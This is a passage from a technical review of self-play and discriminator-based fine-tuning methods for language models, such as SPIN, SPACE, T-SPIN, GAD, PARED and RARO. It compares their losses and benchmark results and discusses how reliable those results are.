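The average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. Almost four fifths of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while scores on Winogrande and MMLU fell slightly. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades chat answers out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds.

The sample responses are more mixed than the scores. One prompt gives two addresses in Bonn and asks whether they are the same place. The model wrongly answered yes at the start and after one round, then correctly answered no after two. Another prompt asks how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compares with its neighbours. The target response includes a disclaimer about having no current data and suggests official statistics. After three rounds, the model's response also began with a disclaimer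 about having no recent data, but then cited a consultancy report with growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8%, which the model may well have made up.

The DPO model in the table started from the same checkpoint and trained on about 62,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. SPIN overtook it in the second round, and half of SPIN's final lead came from GSM8K. The two datasets contain different prompts and texts, and OpenAI's models contributed to both, so this result does not show that target responses are more useful than preferences. The methods also seem to teach partly different things. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO after the fourth round of SPIN, the average rose to 64.05. Scores rose by 5 points on TruthfulQA and 4 on Winogrande but fell by 1 on GSM8K.

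### Fresh responses or longer training

An extra epoch of SFT lowered the average by about a point, so the gain from SPIN does not come simply from training on the targets again. In single-epoch runs with 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 pairs, larger sets gave larger improvements.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the later rounds were necessary. Longer training on the first round's responses never reached the score of a second round, so they concluded that the policy needs fresh responses. However, the second round also used twice as many pairs and a new reference model, so any of the three changes could explain the improvement.

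*SPACE* later repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B with its own loss and 50,000 pairs in every round. Longer training on the old responses again levelled off below the second round's performance, so the number of pairs does not explain the gap, at least for this related method.

Several practical problems make the original scores harder to check. Chen and colleagues warn in their code repository that the datasets they shared before 4 April 2024 were incorrect. Hugging Face also replaced the starting checkpoint after their experiments, and different versions of the evaluation software give different scores. A later SPIN score below 63.16 therefore does not by itself show that a replication failed.

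### Mixing in older checkpoints

Alami and colleagues ran one of the few independent tests of SPIN. They had noticed that the released code draws its generated responses from the last two checkpoints. They used Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, and trained only a small set of added weights. Their method, α-SPIN, makes two changes to SPIN.

The first is the extra KL penalty toward the original model, which turns the reference model into the blend

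$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the latest checkpoint and $\pi_0$ the original model. With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary SPIN. With $\alpha$ below 0.8, the policy stayed so close to the original model that its scores barely improved, so the reported experiments use 0.95.

The second change is to draw the generated responses in equal shares from the last $h$ checkpoints. If $h$ is large enough to include every earlier checkpoint, the policy trains against all its earlier versions. Game theorists call this fictitious play, and it is meant to stop a player from reacting only to its opponent's latest strategy.

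After three rounds, α-SPIN averaged 47.60 on the six leaderboard tests with $h = 2$ and 46.69 with $h = 1$. More than half the difference came from GSM8K, where it scored 21.23% with $h = 2$ and 18.12% with $h = 1$. With $h = 1$, which uses only the latest checkpoint as the opponent, the average hardly changed between rounds.

The first round gives a rough estimate of how much of the 3-point gap could be due to chance. No earlier checkpoints exist in that round, so the two settings should be equivalent, yet their GSM8K scores were 19.33% and 18.20%. The 3-point gap is larger than this 1.13-point difference, but not by much.

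The evidence for the KL penalty is weaker. Alami and colleagues compare α-SPIN with ordinary SPIN only in charts of MT-Bench scores, where α-SPIN looks better on humanities and science questions and about the same on maths and coding. Fictitious play gave small improvements in writing and science and a slight decline in reasoning.

They also tried drawing the generated responses from the blended reference model, as the derivation of the loss requires. This is difficult because blending the probabilities of whole responses is not the same as blending the probabilities of each token. They trained a separate sampler to do this, and performance got worse from the second round on.

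### Reruns in which SPIN stalls

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* and *SPACE* both found that SPIN's performance improves at first and then declines. The first paper introduces a new loss called T-SPIN, and the second introduces one called SPACE. Both papers use 50,000 UltraChat targets and five rounds, with separate runs starting from Zephyr-7B-SFT and from Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. Each paper averages results over ten tests, but they share only eight, so the average scores are comparable only within a paper.

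| Paper | Starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | Zephyr | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| | | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| | Mistral | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| | | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
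| *SPACE* | Zephyr | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| | | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| | Mistral | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| | | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

The six people who wrote *SPACE* also wrote *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, with one additional co-author. For SPIN on Zephyr, the two papers report third-round scores that are identical to two decimal places on all eight shared tests, although the other rounds differ. The third-round scores presumably come from one model, so the peak in that round is a single observation.

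For the first three rounds, the reruns support Chen and colleagues' results more than the averages suggest. *SPACE* includes all six of the original leaderboard tests, and on those six its SPIN run from Zephyr rises from 57.4 to 61.2 in three rounds. That is a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 in the original. The average then falls to 60.2 by the fifth round, while Chen and colleagues' average still rose slightly in the fourth, their last.

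The settings may explain that difference. Chen and colleagues used a lower learning rate and a larger $\lambda$ in the late rounds, which limited how much the policy could get worse. They also kept the previous round's responses in the data. The reruns used only the newest responses, and α-SPIN made almost no progress in that setting.

Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for models that have already been through SFT, so starting from plain Mistral is another departure from their setup. SPIN does worst from this starting point, and SPACE has its largest lead there. From Zephyr, SPACE's final score is only 0.75 points above SPIN's best round. On the original six tests, SPACE gained 4.3 points from Zephyr, less than the 5.0 that Chen and colleagues reported for SPIN.

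### Whether the loss becomes constant

Both papers attribute the stall to the shrinking difference between the policy's responses and the targets as the policy improves. If a generated response $y'$ is identical to the target $y$, their scores cancel and the loss for that pair is $\log 2$, regardless of the policy. The papers conclude that SPIN's loss then becomes constant, so every policy is optimal and the policy can drift during training.

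This is correct for identical pairs. It would also be correct for a linear loss, because the average scores of the target and generated responses cancel when their distributions match. But SPIN uses the logistic loss, and matching distributions can still produce pairs of different responses. In the museum example, where people give the three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two people asked separately would give different replies 62% of the time, and the loss on those pairs still depends on the policy.

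Chen and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove that, once the distributions match, the expected loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for every policy. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, the expected loss equals $\log 2$ only if the score gap is zero for every pair that can occur, which means the policy is unchanged from the checkpoint.

If the checkpoint matches the target exactly and training shifts the policy's probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected loss with $\lambda = 1$ rises from 0.693 to 0.740. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the policy back toward the target on average.

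The pull can be very weak, however. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same shift raises the loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6936, about a hundredth as much. For small shifts, the increase is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{4}\,\text{Var}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right],$$

so it shrinks with the square of $\lambda$.

Sampling noise is therefore a more likely cause of trouble than a constant loss. Even when neither response in a pair is better or more typical, the loss pushes one up and the other down. The pushes cancel over all possible pairs, but not over the 50,000 in the dataset. They shrink only in proportion to $\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ makes the noise large relative to the pull toward the target. This also gives a reason for Chen and colleagues' switch to $\lambda = 5.0$ late in training, which makes the minimum about 2,500 times as steep as it is with $\lambda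 = 0.1$.

The gap between the generated and target responses had probably not nearly closed either. Starting from plain Mistral, SPIN barely improved the model even in the first round, when the generated responses were still easy to tell apart from the targets. For example, when asked which song a singer had dedicated to his grandfather, the model before SPIN training listed four titles.

### T-SPIN: a fixed point of comparison

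T-SPIN adds a third response to each pair, $y_0$, which the original model generates before training starts. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic loss, as in SPIN.

The second term rewards the policy for preferring the latest checkpoint's responses to the original model's. The defaults are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with $\beta = 0$ in the first round, when the latest checkpoint is the original model.

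Fine-tuning from Zephyr ended with an average score of 41.79 without the second term and 43.47 with it. Most of the benefit appeared in the second round, where the averages were 39.45 without the term and 42.56 with it. If the term helped by countering a vanishing gap, the benefit would be expected to appear later. A simpler explanation is that comparisons with old responses keep the policy from returning to old mistakes, as in DITTO. The results for α-SPIN with two checkpoints also suggest this.

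T-SPIN also removes the reference model, so a response's score is its log-probability. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* motivates this change with measurements from SPIN's second and third rounds. The targets had higher rewards than the generated responses but lower log-probabilities, and in nearly half the samples the reward and the log-probability disagreed. The paper treats this mismatch as a flaw because a model generates text according to its probabilities.

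But a policy that matches the target distribution would often show the same pattern. If the target for one prompt is "No, try Tuesday." and the generated response is "No.", a perfect policy gives the target a probability of 0.2 and the generated response 0.5. SPIN's score allows for this because it measures how far each probability has moved from the checkpoint's. T-SPIN's loss instead pushes the policy to make the rarer response more probable than the common one. Length also complicates the measurement, since longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities.

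Removing the reference model also changes where training can stop. Without the second term, the exact solution of a round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If the checkpoint already matches the target, the ratio is 1 for every reply, and the best policy gives each of the three museum replies a probability of one third. The second term has a tenth of the weight and would usually change these probabilities only a little. T-SPIN can therefore move a model away from the target distribution after the model has matched it, whereas SPIN would leave the model there. Real training stops long before the exact solution, so this doesn't necessarily hurt test scores, but T-SPIN's higher scores are not evidence that it matches the targets more closely.

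### Target responses that lose probability

*SPACE* identifies a second, better-supported problem. SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the target and generated responses, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the generated response's score drops more. In the first round of SPIN, the researchers observed that the reward margin grew while the reward of the target responses fell.

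Suppose the log-probability of a target drops by 10 and that of the generated response drops by 30. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the score gap is 2 and SPIN's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the target is now about 22,000 times less probable. The lost probability must go to other responses, which the loss for this pair does not control.

The fall in the target reward matters because of what the average reward measures:

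$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_t)-D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

If it is negative, the policy has a higher SFT loss on SPIN's training data than the checkpoint had, so at least by that measure, SPIN moved the policy away from the texts it was supposed to imitate.

SPACE scores the two responses separately. With equal numbers of each and $h_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)\big)$, its loss is

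$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y)\big)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\sigma\big(-h_\theta(y')\big)\right].$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of a discriminator whose log-odds are the log ratio, so one round of exact minimization makes the policy match the target, as in SPIN with $\lambda = 1$. In the example above, making both responses less probable would raise SPACE's loss from 1.39 to about 10, so the policy can no longer lower its loss that way.

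The target reward rose in SPACE's first round, then stayed near zero in the second and third. The researchers take this to mean that the policy found a nearly optimal distribution early and then explored around it. But when training started from Mistral, the average test score rose from 50.18 after the first round to 51.83 after the third. If the rewards are representative, the policy improved on the tests without getting closer to the targets. The generated responses kept losing probability in every round, so the later gains may come from making the model's own flawed responses less likely.

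Generating more responses per target helped only at first. With three per target instead of one, the first-round average rose from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both settings averaged 51.83. Seven per target gave 51.75 and made each round's training almost four times as long.

The squared loss of Li and colleagues, who belong to a different group, limits the reward. If $c$ is the weight of the penalty on squared rewards, the best reward for a response is

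$$r(y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p(y)-\pi_t(y)}{p(y)+\pi_t(y)}=\frac{2D^*(y)-1}{c},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. It is the optimal discriminator's output $D^*$ on a different scale, so this line of work has arrived at essentially the same bounded reward as VARL. Li and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier self-play methods on several families of models.

### Where the gains come from

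Much of T-SPIN's advantage in average score comes from two tests, GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as "write in more than 400 words". Together they account for 88% of T-SPIN's gain over the Zephyr starting model and 47% of its lead over SPIN in the last round. SFT on all 200,000 targets averages 42.01 and scores slightly higher than T-SPIN on GSM8K. IFEval alone accounts for about four fifths of T-SPIN's lead over SFT.

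The starting model, Zephyr-7B-SFT, is strangely weak on GSM8K and IFEval. It is Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat200k, and it scores 25.85% and 2.76%, while Mistral-7B without fine-tuning scores 37.68% and 23.63%. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* also reports a separate fine-tuning of Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, which scored 43.69% and 33.22%. That model's benchmark average was 44.17, higher than any T-SPIN reached from Zephyr. Zephyr's low scores may be due to the prompt format or the training settings.

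Much of Zephyr's gain from self-play may therefore be ability that Mistral already had and Hugging Face's fine-tuning suppressed. The same may be true in the 2024 experiment, where SPIN's largest gain raised the GSM8K score from 26.76% to 38.97%. That is close to plain Mistral's score in the reruns, though the evaluation software may differ.

SFT is also a stronger baseline than the original experiment suggested. Chen and colleagues found that another epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k made Zephyr worse, but in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, more SFT on the same dataset raised Zephyr's average by 3.5 points, almost entirely through gains on GSM8K and IFEval. With the same 50,000 targets, SFT averaged 40.65, while SPIN averaged 40.62 after five rounds and 41.14 at its best. A round of SPIN also scored below SFT in the Self-Rewarding PPO experiments.

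The paper also claims that T-SPIN needs a quarter as many targets as SFT. The Zephyr results cannot support this, because that model had already trained on all 200,000. Plain Mistral is a fairer test. Starting from it, T-SPIN with 50,000 targets ended at 45.02, compared with 44.17 for SFT with 200,000. T-SPIN needed four rounds to overtake SFT, so it used fewer targets but probably not less computing time.

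Many of the differences between rounds are small enough to be chance. GSM8K has about 1,000 test problems, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, before counting the randomness of training. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, SPIN falls half a point on average from its peak on Zephyr. Repeating an experiment can change individual scores far more. After five rounds from Zephyr, SPIN scored 22.88% on IFEval in one paper and 11.75% in the other.

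All these experiments except those of Li and colleagues use UltraChat's model-written targets and models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. They give reasonable evidence that a few rounds of self-play can raise test scores and that responses from older checkpoints help, but little evidence about learning from human-written responses.

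## Experiments with a separate discriminator and model-written targets

Most experiments with a separate discriminator use targets that another model wrote. A developer can get an answer to any prompt in any style for just the cost of running that model. Researchers can also give the teacher and student models the same tests and measure how much of the gap between them training closes. This comparison is harder when thousands of different people wrote the targets.

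A discriminator is unnecessary when the teacher's token probabilities are available, because they give the log density ratio directly. But many of the strongest models return only text, as people do, so these experiments resemble the human case in that respect. They can show whether a discriminator extracts a better training signal from finished responses than SFT does, though they are weak evidence about human-written targets.

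### Learning from GPT-5's answers

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research call their method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). They took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-5-Chat answer them. The students were five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each student first trained on the answers with SFT for one epoch, while a discriminator of the same size learned to tell the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. Two epochs of adversarial training followed. For comparison, they also trained the original models with SFT alone for three epochs on the same text.

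GPT-4o graded each answer against a reference answer it had written. A score near 50 apparently means the two were about equally good. The main test used 500 held-out prompts from the same collection, and the table shows average scores across the three other test sets.

| Student | Main test: start | SFT | GAD | Other tests: start | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
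| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat SFT for every student. The teacher scored 51.7 on the main test, 3 points above the 7B Qwen model before fine-tuning. SFT closed a sixth of that gap and GAD closed 70%. In almost all comparisons with the starting model or the SFT model, human annotators preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other model's answer less than 30% of the time.

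The 14B student outscored its teacher on all four test sets. Perfect imitation would only have equalled the teacher's score, so something else must have raised the student's. One possible explanation is the length of its answers, which averaged 439 tokens on the main test after GAD, compared with 329 for the teacher, 322 for the student before training and 319 after SFT. The other four students also wrote longer answers than the teacher after GAD, and GPT-4o's grading instructions mention level of detail.

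The SFT version of the 14B model also shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD version did. Chi and colleagues conclude that SFT memorises local phrasing while GAD learns the teacher's overall style. That may be true, but the SFT model was closer to the teacher in both length and wording, even though it scored lower.

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, about 48 per run, and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable response lengths. This adds some uncertainty, because it probably raises all the scores a little and it favours the method whose scores fluctuate more.

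GAD still beat SFT in seven of eight comparisons when a weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the targets for the two Llama students.

### Eight features instead of the whole text

GAD's discriminator has billions of parameters and processes the full response, whereas PARED, by Wiliński and colleagues, uses the eight-feature logistic regression described earlier. Its main experiment used 2,000 prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 answered each prompt twice, once for an adult and once for a child, which gave 4,000 targets. A single policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained to answer both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each.

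Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model on 400 held-out prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the pair counted as a tie and was excluded from the win rate.

| Training | Win rate from the unmodified model | Win rate after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone, 4,000 targets | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, target against the policy's own response | 46.9% | 82.0% |
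| Reinforcement learning on the two quality ratings | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| PARED without the length feature | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| SFT alone, 500 targets | – | 57.9% |
| PARED, 500 targets | 64.6% | 65.5% |

Applying PARED after SFT raised the score by almost 7 points, with gains for both audiences. The 95% confidence interval, 83.0% to 88.2%, lies above the one for SFT alone but overlaps the one for DPO, 78.9% to 84.7%. These intervals account only for the limited number of test prompts. Wiliński and colleagues note that the intervals leave out the randomness of training and the quirks of the single judge.

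Gemma 3 27B supplies PARED's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, so the gain might come from those ratings rather than from the targets. To test this, a baseline used reinforcement learning to maximise the average of the two ratings. Starting from the unmodified model, it did as well as PARED, which suggests that the discriminator added little there. After SFT, the baseline made the model worse, while PARED improved it. So how the discriminator weights the features to fit the targets seems to matter once the policy has learned the basics.

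When training started from the unmodified model, PARED with all eight features did worse than SFT. Removing one feature, response length, raised its win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%, above that of SFT. Removing it changed the result more than adding an SFT stage did in that version, so a developer who picks the features by hand has a lot of influence over the outcome.

Two further experiments gave mixed results. The first used Gemma 3 4B as the policy, with the same targets. SFT brought no improvement (50.1%), while PARED reached 51.7% from the unmodified model and 61.8% after SFT. All of PARED's improvement over SFT came from the child audience. Maximising the two ratings after SFT reached 75.9%. The second experiment used Qwen again, with UltraFeedback prompts and targets written by DeepSeek-V3.2. SFT reached 56.1%, and PARED did better from the unmodified model (71.7%) than after SFT (66.6%).

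Wiliński and colleagues also measured how far the policy's features were from those of held-out targets. Starting from the unmodified model, PARED cut this distance by 69% for Qwen on the main dataset and by 78% on UltraFeedback, but by only 10% for Gemma. In the reported runs that started from SFT, the distance grew. In the setup with the highest win rate, training therefore moved the policy away from the targets, even on the eight features it was meant to match. The judge may have preferred the result for reasons that have little to do with imitation.

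### A separate reward compared with a log ratio

The DPO runs in the PARED experiments closely resemble a single round of SPIN, since they pair each target with a response from the policy. They improved the model only when run after SFT, and by less than PARED did. This is some evidence that a separate discriminator works better than a log-ratio reward, although one round is not a full test of SPIN.

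In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues used UltraChat to compare SPIN with their own method, which alternates between training a separate reward model and training the policy. They started with another of Hugging Face's fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. The model's average on the six leaderboard tests rose from 60.03 to 62.76 in two rounds, and its MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.60.

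Their SPIN run scored 6.16 on MT-Bench after one round but only 3.29 after two, whereas the score in the original SPIN experiments was still rising after three. The second round therefore probably failed for a reason specific to this run, so it is a poor basis for ranking the methods. The comparison with the starting model is more informative. That model already solved 39.88% of the GSM8K problems, far more than the one Chen and colleagues used, so it had less suppressed ability to recover. Its GSM8K score rose by only 1.4 points, and almost two thirds of the total gain came from TruthfulQA.

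In a second experiment, the teacher was a 6.9-billion-parameter model already trained on human preferences between summaries. It wrote 10,000 summaries to train a 1-billion-parameter student. GPT-4o preferred the student's summaries to the teacher's 24% of the time after SFT, and training with the learned reward raised this to 33%. The reward model also became better at predicting which summaries people preferred, although its training data included no human judgments. The teacher's summaries evidently contained information about the preferences the teacher had been trained on.

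Training a reward model this way can make it better at judging some kinds of responses and worse at judging others. The one trained on UltraChat improved from 55.9% to 69.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. But its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, no better than guessing.

### Targets that contain only answers

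Models usually write out their reasoning before answering hard problems, but datasets often contain only the answers. SFT has trouble using such data because properly raising the probability of a target answer would require summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. A discriminator that reads only the final answer avoids this problem, since it rewards an answer that looks right regardless of the reasoning that came before it.

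*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) builds a method called RARO on this idea. Its discriminator, called a critic, is a language model that reasons in words. The critic is given a target answer and a policy answer to the same question and must pick out the target or declare a tie. Reinforcement learning trains a single network to act as both policy and critic.

In the mathematical tasks, the policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the target and 0.6 for a tie. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure.

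The targets came from a different source for each task. For Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 from four given numbers, GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers discarded puzzles it could not solve. For DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 maths problems, they used the dataset's own final answers. For poetry, they used about 40,000 poems by human poets from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem.

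The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the poet's. All the policies were Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions, and RARO started from them without SFT.

| Task and model size | Start | SFT | RARO | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
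| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO's lead over SFT reflects both its training method and its use of reasoning, because the SFT model learned to answer immediately while RARO's policy could use 2,048 tokens of reasoning. On Countdown, the SFT model scored 40.7% regardless of its token limit, while RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096.

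A fairer baseline also lets the model reason, then rewards it according to the probability it assigns to the target answer. RARO beat this baseline on DeepMath by 3.6, 6.0 and 8.2 points as model size increased. On Countdown, the baseline stayed at 2.2%.

In DeepMath, the critic sees the correct answer, so its task is close to checking against an answer key. The result shows that a model can learn this checking from the data, with some loss compared with a real verifier. It does not show that a critic can recognise good mathematics by its style. Countdown is a better test of whether the critic can do more than match answers, because many puzzles have several solutions and the critic must work out whether a different expression also equals 24.

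Poems can't be checked against a correct answer, and poetry is the only one of the three tasks with human-written targets. The discriminator-trained models' win rate against the human poets rose with model size, from 7.8% at 1.5B to 17.2% at 3B and 25.0% at 7B, while SFT never exceeded 5.9%. But GPT-5 judged the poems on literary quality and on how well they followed prompts it had written, so a higher win rate does not establish that the poems read more like a person's. The rewards also fluctuated during training.

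RARO's training steps took 15% to 32% longer than steps with a verifier. On Countdown, it also needed more steps because the critic must first learn to judge responses. Cai and colleagues recommend the method for tasks where no verifier exists.

### Choosing among drafts

A discriminator can also pick the best of several drafts without changing the policy, although it wasn't trained for this task. Wiliński and colleagues trained PARED's discriminators to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Given a random held-out answer from each model, the discriminators scored GPT-5.1's higher about 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The discriminators then chose the best of 16 drafts by GPT-OSS-20B for each prompt. The judge preferred the chosen draft to a random other one in only 58.2% of the decided comparisons. The researchers suspect that the 16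 drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The features that distinguish the two models may also vary little between drafts by the same model.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, worried that a classifier comparing GPT-4's responses with a small model's would learn the verbs and formatting GPT-4 tends to use instead of what made its responses good. So they first fine-tuned the small model on GPT-4's responses, then trained the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's output from the original model's. Both sets of responses come from nearly the same network, so most of the differences should reflect what the model learned from GPT-4's responses.

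The ideal classifier of this kind has log-odds of $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Self-Rewarding PPO later computed the same log ratio directly from the two models' probabilities.

Sun and van der Schaar used the classifier only to choose among the SFT model's drafts and did no reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, the policy was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 25,600 targets, and for helpfulness it was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with 42,700. GPT-4, which had also written the targets, compared the selected responses with the SFT model's ordinary ones. The selected responses won 68% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 18%, and they won 93% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 3%.

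The classifier did about as well as a reward model trained on human preferences, winning more often on harmlessness and less often on helpfulness. Public reward models also scored its choices higher than those of classifiers trained on GPT-4's own text, which supports the concern about origin. The high win rates are partly due to very strong selection. The selected responses had a KL divergence of about 10 from the SFT policy, while choosing the best of 16 drafts gives at most about 1.8.

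RARO's critic also helped select answers. When it judged a knockout tournament between 16 answers from the 7B policy, DeepMath accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Throughout training, the critic had compared pairs of answers to the same question, which is nearly the same task as judging a tournament match.

### Matching features without training a discriminator

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, leave out the trained discriminator. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and uses its internal activations, taken at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth, as the feature map $\phi$. For each prompt, the policy writes $n$ continuations $y_1,\dots,y_n$. If $y_t$ is the target, continuation $j$ gets the reward

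$$r_j = 2\,\phi(y_j)\cdot\Big(\phi(y_t)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(y_k)\Big).$$

A continuation gets a higher reward the more it resembles the target and a lower one the more it resembles the policy's other continuations, which discourages the policy from writing the same thing every time. For example, if the target's feature vector is (1, 0) and two continuations have feature vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), their rewards are 0.4 and −1.2.

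EBFT's reward is closely related to a discriminator. Suppose a discriminator's score is a weighted sum of the features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. Wiliński and colleagues point out that the largest possible gap between the average scores of targets and policy responses equals the distance between the average features of the two groups. The weights that produce this gap point from the policy's average features toward the targets' average features, and the bracket in the formula estimates this direction for a single prompt. EBFT in effect calculates a simple discriminator afresh at every update, so there is no second network to train or keep up to date with the policy.

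Jelassi and colleagues combined this reward with the ordinary SFT loss and tested the combination on programming and translation. EBFT was more accurate than SFT and about as accurate as reinforcement learning with a verifier. It also gave held-out target text a higher probability than SFT did, even though SFT trains for this directly. Training with the verifier greatly lowered this probability. By this measure, EBFT brought the policy closer to the targets. Although the policy wrote only 8 tokens at a time during training, its features also matched the targets better in longer texts.

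A developer may therefore not need to train a discriminator to improve on SFT. But the experiments did not test a trained discriminator, which might have done even better. EBFT also compares only average features and needs a target for every training prompt.

### Gains over supervised fine-tuning

The studies use different scales, so results can only be compared within a row. The last column covers training that started from an instruction-following model without SFT on the targets.

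| Experiment | Measure | SFT | Discriminator after SFT | Discriminator without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o score | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| PARED, Qwen2.5 3B, 4,000 targets | Win rate | 79.0% | 85.8% | 72.1% |
| PARED, Qwen2.5 3B, 500 targets | Win rate | 57.9% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| PARED, Gemma 3 4B | Win rate | 50.1% | 61.8% | 51.7% |
| PARED, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 56.1% | 66.6% | 71.7% |
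| Learned reward, 1B summariser | Win rate against the teacher | 24% | 33% | – |
| RARO, Countdown, 1.5B | Accuracy | 40.7% | – | 54.4% |
| RARO, DeepMath, 7B | Accuracy | 42.3% | – | 57.5% |

Discriminator training beat SFT alone in all six experiments that ran it after SFT and in six of the seven that ran it without SFT. In the experiments without SFT, though, Gemma's lead could easily be due to chance, and much of RARO's comes from the extra reasoning. Running SFT first usually worked better. Chi and colleagues think this is because a discriminator identifies an untrained student's answers too easily to give useful feedback. UltraFeedback is the exception, but the cause is unclear because it differs from the main PARED experiment in its prompts, teacher and audience.

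GAD used more compute than SFT in these comparisons. Both methods went through the prompts the same number of times, but GAD also sampled eight responses to each prompt and trained a second network. A developer could instead use the extra compute for a larger student or more targets.

The gains on Countdown and DeepMath are the most reliable because a program checked the answers. The results in all the other rows depend on scores from a language model, which can be higher for longer or more polished responses. Developers had already instruction-tuned every model in the last column, so these experiments do not test whether a discriminator could replace SFT for a model that has only been pre-trained.

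## Experiments in which people wrote the target text

Only a few experiments have trained a policy toward human-written text. Each policy had to repair programs as a programmer would, write stories as varied as people's, or pass for a particular person.

### Bug fixes

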